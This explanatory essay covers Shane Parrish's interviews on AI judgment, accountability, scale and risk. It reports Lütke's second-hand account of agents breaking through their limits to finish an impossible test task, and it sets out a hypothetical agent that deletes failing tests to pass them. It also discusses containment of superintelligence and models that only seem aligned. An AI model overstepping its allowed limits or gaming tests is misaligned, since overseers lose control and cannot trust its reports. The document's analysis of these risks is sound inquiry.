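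Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives firmer numbers. It estimates that in August 2026 Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. Claude investigated how staff had carried them out, and a separate Claude model rated how much of each task the AI had done. "Led" means that the AI did most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervised. None of the work measured was fully autonomous.

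Claude rated Claude, which is an obvious weakness, but generous marking would not easily explain a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months. The bigger limitation for Parrish's question is that leading a task is different from deciding that it was worth doing, and a person still wrote the instruction. Another Anthropic test comes closer to measuring judgment. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic took difficult moments from real research sessions and compared Claude's choice of next step with the human researcher's. Claude matched the human's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026.

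Research suits AI because an experiment usually shows fairly soon whether the choice was good. AI should learn judgment fastest where feedback is quick and plentiful, which is also where Kahneman and Klein would trust an expert's intuition. This is awkward for Parrish's forecast, because people would lose their advantage first where their judgment is best. They would keep it longest on rare, slow decisions such as mergers, where nobody has shown that their judgment is much good. Even there, a model can read about thousands of mergers, many more than any manager will see.

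Parrish's prediction may still hold for some years. CFA Institute's *The Perils of Declining Judgment in the Age of AI* (2026) cites evidence that firms adopting AI hire fewer junior staff. That would leave fewer people to learn what senior staff know but haven't written down, so experienced people could become scarce before AI is ready to replace them.

### Who answers for the decision?

Lütke's argument holds even if AI gets better at judgment than people, because he thinks a machine can inform a decision but can't take responsibility for it. He told Parrish that he doesn't think AI is "bad at judgment", but he uses his council of AI agents to prepare his own judgment. He said that a trader who sets up a perfect screen of market data still has to make the decision.

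Parrish pressed Lütke, asking, "If AI got better than you, would you actually let it run Shopify?" Lütke said, "Oh yeah, of course," but then took most of it back. He said nobody would have any recourse against a company led by machines, because they "can't go to jail for doing something wrong". People did go to jail over Enron, the energy company that collapsed after an accounting fraud. Lütke's two answers are consistent if he means that a better AI could make the decisions as long as a person was accountable for them.

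Commoncog's *How to Use AI Without Becoming Stupid*, a 2025 essay for business readers, makes the same point with the example of a $500 million loss. An executive who blamed the loss on ChatGPT would sound like someone who did what a hammer told him. This is the best reply to Shankar because it depends on how society treats AI rather than on how clever AI is. Even if Claude's 64% rose to 99%, nobody could sue Claude or send it to prison.

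But the reply supports Parrish's forecast less than it might seem to. The law already holds companies responsible, and a company isn't a person either. Air Canada had to honour a policy that its chatbot invented, although no employee had exercised judgment about it. A firm could also keep someone on mainly to sign things and take the blame, and that person wouldn't need to think clearly.

Being responsible for an AI's work only involves judgment if the person can tell when the AI is wrong, which is hard when it is usually right. Commoncog describes an education company that asked teachers to correct AI-written feedback on essays. The teachers said it took longer than writing the feedback themselves. Checking AI work well requires the "deep fluency" that Parrish thinks people get from writing, so his argument about learning and Lütke's about responsibility support each other. But if one person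 can answer for the work of 50 agents, the rewards could be as disproportionate as Parrish expects and still go to very few people.

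## How do Parrish and his guests see the scale and the dangers of AI?

In September 2025 Parrish opened his interview with the technology analyst Benedict Evans by asking for his most controversial take on AI. Evans described himself as a centrist. In the transcript on Farnam Street's *Benedict Evans*, he says AI is the biggest thing since the iPhone, but "only the biggest thing since the iPhone". He sees it as a platform shift, a change in the basic technology that new products and companies build on. He expects people to build on AI for 10 or 15 years before something else comes along, and says that in ten years "it'll just be software". He thinks it will affect jobs and productivity about as much as earlier platform shifts did.

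Parrish asked his Farnam Street newsletter readers what if AI is another platform shift and not the "civilization-transforming revolution everyone's claiming". The question doesn't commit him to Evans's answer, but it makes Evans sound like a lone dissenter. Parrish had another doubter, Scilipoti, on the show a month later.

### How big a change is it?

Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chairman, had given Parrish a more ambitious standard for AI in April 2025. In Farnam Street's summary, he defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can do any task a person can do at a computer, at least as well, including in fields it wasn't trained in. Taylor also pointed out that a lack of intelligence isn't always what limits progress. A new drug has to go through clinical trials however clever its designer is. So AI could meet Taylor's definition and still change medicine no faster than Evans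 expects.

In April 2026, Parrish asked Greg Brockman whether AI was "going parabolic", market slang for a curve that keeps getting steeper. According to the chapter list in Metacast's *Ai Goes Parabolic* (2026), they spent about a minute on this before discussing how much of OpenAI's code AI now writes. Brockman said "it's hard to know what percent is not" written by AI. At an investors' event the same month, he estimated that the company was 80% of the way to AGI, according to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's Greg Brockman* (2026). That figure is only an impression, since nobody knows how hard the remaining 20% will be.

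The evidence since then favors Brockman. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Willison (2026) counts three big jumps in the abilities of models and coding agents between November 2025 and November 2026 in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told an International Monetary Fund audience in October to expect rapid change. Clark (2026) went further in his newsletter, *Import AI 477*, and called the present "the early stages of the singularity", a point after which technology changes too fast for anyone to predict.

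One claim Evans made to Parrish now looks wrong, though his reasoning holds up rather well. Farnam Street's list of his key ideas includes the claim that AI struggles with true originality because training penalises unusual answers. He contrasted such AI with AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, which had an external score to learn from. Alpöge and Claude's proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so mathematics now offers the kind of external score that AlphaGo had.

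Evans had not given up the platform-shift view by September 2026. In *AI Eats the World*, from November 2025, Evans (2025) allowed that this shift differs in one way, because people knew more in advance about PCs, the web and smartphones. In February 2026, when a developer's viral post claimed that everything had changed since the autumn, Evans (2026) told his readers to read it "not to agree, but to see the psychology". In May, in *AI eats the world*, Evans (2026) still listed generative AI as the next in a series after mainframes, PCs, the web and smartphones. His November talk, listed in *Presentations* as "AI Questions", is his first since 2023 not called "AI eats the world". A title is thin evidence, but the change may mean he is less sure.

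Evans (2026) makes his best recent argument, about how slowly companies change, in *AI, tools and transformation*. He writes that most people aren't tool-builders. A good divorce lawyer thinks about her clients all day, not about what software could do for her. Even when somebody sees a better way to pay invoices, the change may involve 500 people in five departments, and using AI to write the code in five minutes doesn't make them agree any sooner.

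Lütke called AI the largest platform shift he has seen and told Parrish that the share of people who build things with software would rise from 1% to about 10%. That would be a huge change for the software business, but about 90% of people still wouldn't build anything with software, so Lütke and Evans disagree less on this point than they seem to.

Evans's view has two problems as a guide to the future. It rests on four past cases, a small sample like the one that made Parrish doubt Google's 20% time. Earlier platforms also did little to help invent their successors, whereas Claude, by Anthropic's estimate, already leads about a quarter of the company's AI research. If that share keeps growing, the next shift may take less than 10 or 15 years.

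Evans also calls his view a "base case", which leaves room for other outcomes. In November 2026 Dwarkesh Patel recorded a conversation between the researchers Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo about the chance that an "intelligence explosion" produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. According to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil puts the chance at around 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%. Someone who accepts Erdil's figure can think Evans is probably right about the next two years and still want a plan in case he is wrong.

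### Agents and Goodhart's law

Lütke raised the dangers himself while explaining why machines shouldn't lead a company. By his second-hand account in the Farnam Street transcript, OpenAI's agents were recently given a test task that was impossible as set and broke through their limits to complete it. He called this an extreme form of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

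He gave an example from Shopify. Investors in software companies watch churn, the rate at which customers leave, and some of Shopify's investors wrote papers calling it the most important thing to manage. That makes sense for Salesforce, whose customers are established businesses. But many people open a Shopify store as an experiment, close it when nothing sells and try again later. The founder of the clothing brand Gymshark succeeded with his sixth store. A team trying to reduce churn could do it by discouraging beginners, which is the opposite of what Shopify wants. Lütke had to correct this mistake twice, three years apart.

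With an AI agent, the same thing can happen much faster. Suppose a developer wants software that works but can't fully specify what "works" means, as nobody can, so she tells the agent to make all the tests pass. The agent can repair the code or delete the failing tests, and either gives a perfect score. The harder the code is to repair, the stronger the incentive to take a shortcut, and a more capable agent will find shortcuts the developer never thought of. An agent could game the automated tests that made Lütke's work on Liquid so easy to check in the same way.

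Goodhart's law is therefore a reason to expect some of these problems to get worse as AI improves. They also become harder to catch, because a developer who trains an agent until it passes a safety test has made the test a target too.

### Can people contain something smarter than they are?

Parrish responded to the story about the test by asking how people could create superintelligence (AI much more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks) and then "have the hubris to think that we can contain it".

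Before answering, Lütke said the labs were asking the same thing, and that he had been "quite dismissive" of it because "alignment folks and the doomers" had argued so badly. He thought they had acted hysterically and tied themselves to implausible ideas, such as an AI that becomes vastly smarter than people and kills them all with nanobots within seconds. He said this had cost them status, but he was glad the field also had "more measured people".

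When Parrish asked whether anyone can contain a superintelligence, Lütke talked about how well the critics communicate, which has no bearing on the question. Parrish said, "What's your take on that though?" and asked again, without the word "hubris". Lütke said yes, of course, "because we have, we did".

When the heating or plumbing in his house fails, Lütke calls someone who can fix it, which lets him keep the illusion that he could do it himself. He says he can live that way because he is "part of a superintelligence called Toronto". In his view, a city knows and can do far more than anyone in it, and people live with it safely because they have built police, laws and other checks to govern it. He expects synthetic superintelligence to arrive on a normal day and add to the intelligence already around us, and he says it is "actually not that big of a deal".

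Parrish would probably have chosen a milder word than "hubris" if he thought containment was easy, though a host can raise an objection he doesn't share. His choice of word suggests that he had real doubts in September 2026. We can't tell from the change of subject how likely he thinks a disaster is, or whether Toronto reassured him.

### Is a city a superintelligence?

The analogy gets several things right. People depend every day on abilities they don't have and couldn't check. Hardly any patient could judge an operation, so patients trust a surgeon because of licences, courts and other surgeons. If AI spreads through society as many separate systems with different owners, such institutions may do more to keep it safe than any single method of containment, however clever. An important threshold can also pass without much fuss.

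But a city is made up of people, who have roughly the same needs as their neighbours, get tired, mostly want to avoid death and prison, and take about 20 years to raise. Toronto's police are about as clever as the people they arrest, while Parrish had asked about something smarter than all of them. For the analogy to apply to his question, either people would have to police minds that can outwit them, or other AIs would have to do it, and somebody would then have to make sure those AIs are on our side.

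Lütke had also just undermined his own analogy by saying that machines can't go to jail, since jail is a large part of how a city governs itself. The obvious fix is to punish the people who own or run the AI instead. This is sensible and would make companies more careful, but it only works while those people can control what the AI does, and Parrish was asking about that control.

Toronto has about three million people who disagree with one another, and much of its safety comes from that. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes AI as a very different sort of city. He told Luisa Rodriguez that the values of "one to 10 minds" could end up directing the whole system. Companies run enormous numbers of copies of the same few models, so a flaw in one model's values is a flaw in every copy. He says that "right now, nobody" gets to decide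 what those values are, because researchers haven't solved alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals that people intend.

Kokotajlo doesn't fit Lütke's description of the doomers either. His timescale is years, not seconds, and he makes forecasts that anyone can check. Patel reports that Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, so by the end of that year Lütke will be able to judge him by his predictions, as Lütke told Parrish people should. Kokotajlo may well be too early, but that wouldn't solve the alignment problem.

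He and Erdil disagree about how AIs that greatly outnumber people would treat them, and about how much comfort to take from the fact that today's models mostly seem nice. The first question improves on Lütke's because it asks what happens to people who have become a small minority in the city. On the second, Goodhart's law suggests taking only limited comfort, since developers train models to seem nice. Much of what alignment researchers worry about is behaviour that satisfies the measure but misses the purpose. Lütke would presumably see this if the subject were churn, because he had explained the problem to Parrish very clearly in business terms.

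Josh Wolfe is most worried about our ability to separate truth from noise. Parrish's notes on their March 2025 episode describe this, rather than "AI itself", as the greatest risk. The worry is closer to Parrish's usual subjects and doesn't depend on AI having goals. It also predates most of the progress described above.

### Why don't the labs slow down?

Taylor thinks Western democracies must lead in AI so that AGI benefits humanity, according to Farnam Street's summary, which adds that safety has to be balanced against geopolitical competition. He also told Parrish that labs have a commercial reason to hurry, because building the fourth-best language model takes enormous capital and may never earn it back, while the value of reaching AGI could be almost unlimited. A lab that falls slightly behind could therefore lose most of its investment.

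That produces a bad incentive even if everyone involved is careful. Suppose two labs would both like to spend three extra months testing a new model. Neither loses its place if both do it, but if only one does, the other gets ahead. Since neither can be sure the other will wait, each has a reason to skip the extra testing.

Parrish asked Brockman what would happen if the United States didn't reach AGI first, and whether other countries were stealing American advances. Kokotajlo offers one answer to the second question. Rodriguez reports that security experts at major labs have told him they assume the Chinese Communist Party has already infiltrated the labs and could take what it wanted. Measures that might keep it out would slow the labs down relative to their competitors. Parrish's question "and then what?" is useful here, because a democracy that races ahead without securing its models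 may be doing costly research that its rival can steal.

OpenAI hides its models' intermediate reasoning to make them harder for competitors to copy, according to Summify's *OpenAI Co-Founder on the AI Race, the Sam Altman Firing*, an automated summary of the interview. This protects the company's lead, but it also gives outsiders less information about why a model did something.

Brockman's other constraint is computing power. In the same summary, he says the world has far too few AI chips for what people want to do with them, so society will have to choose which problems to work on. He describes OpenAI's early and much-criticised spending on data centres as an advantage its competitors now lack. When chips are this scarce, safety testing, which brings in no money, has to compete for them with two uses that do, serving paying customers and training the next model.

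His approach to risk is to release models in stages and learn from what goes wrong. After releasing GPT-3, OpenAI found people using it for medical spam, which nobody had expected, and dealt with it. He compares this to how society developed safety standards for electricity and cars. Releasing in stages works well for problems like the spam, but it would do much less for a mistake that a capable system concealed or one that couldn't be undone.

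Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, takes a different view of the race in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), which proposes laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, let the government block risky training, and impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. He opposes a general pause. A legal wait would bind every American lab, so a careful lab would no longer lose its place to a careless American rival. It wouldn't bind China, so the race that worries Taylor would continue. Kokotajlo and Erdil agree that if superintelligence will need a global treaty, the United States should stop antagonising China. Amodei also has an interest in the rules, since Anthropic is one of the leading labs they would hold in place.

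Evans is wary of strict rules. In Farnam Street's summary, he warns that countries which make it hard to build models and start companies by regulating AI like weapons "can't complain when innovation happens elsewhere". That is a fair description of the drawback, but whether strict rules are still justified depends on how dangerous AI is. Someone who expects it to be "just software" in ten years will naturally think they are not.

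### What has Parrish said himself?

In his essays on AI and the public parts of these interviews, Parrish does not say how governments should regulate AI, whether it could cause human extinction or when superintelligence will arrive. He may have given his views to paying members or elsewhere.

Parrish does ask about the scale and dangers of AI. He asked Lütke how the next 18 to 24 months would go, and Lütke described software that rewrites itself on request. In Metacast's chapter list for the Brockman episode, "What Should AI Regulation Look Like?" lasts about three and a half minutes, and the chapter before it, on data centres in space, lasts nearly eight.
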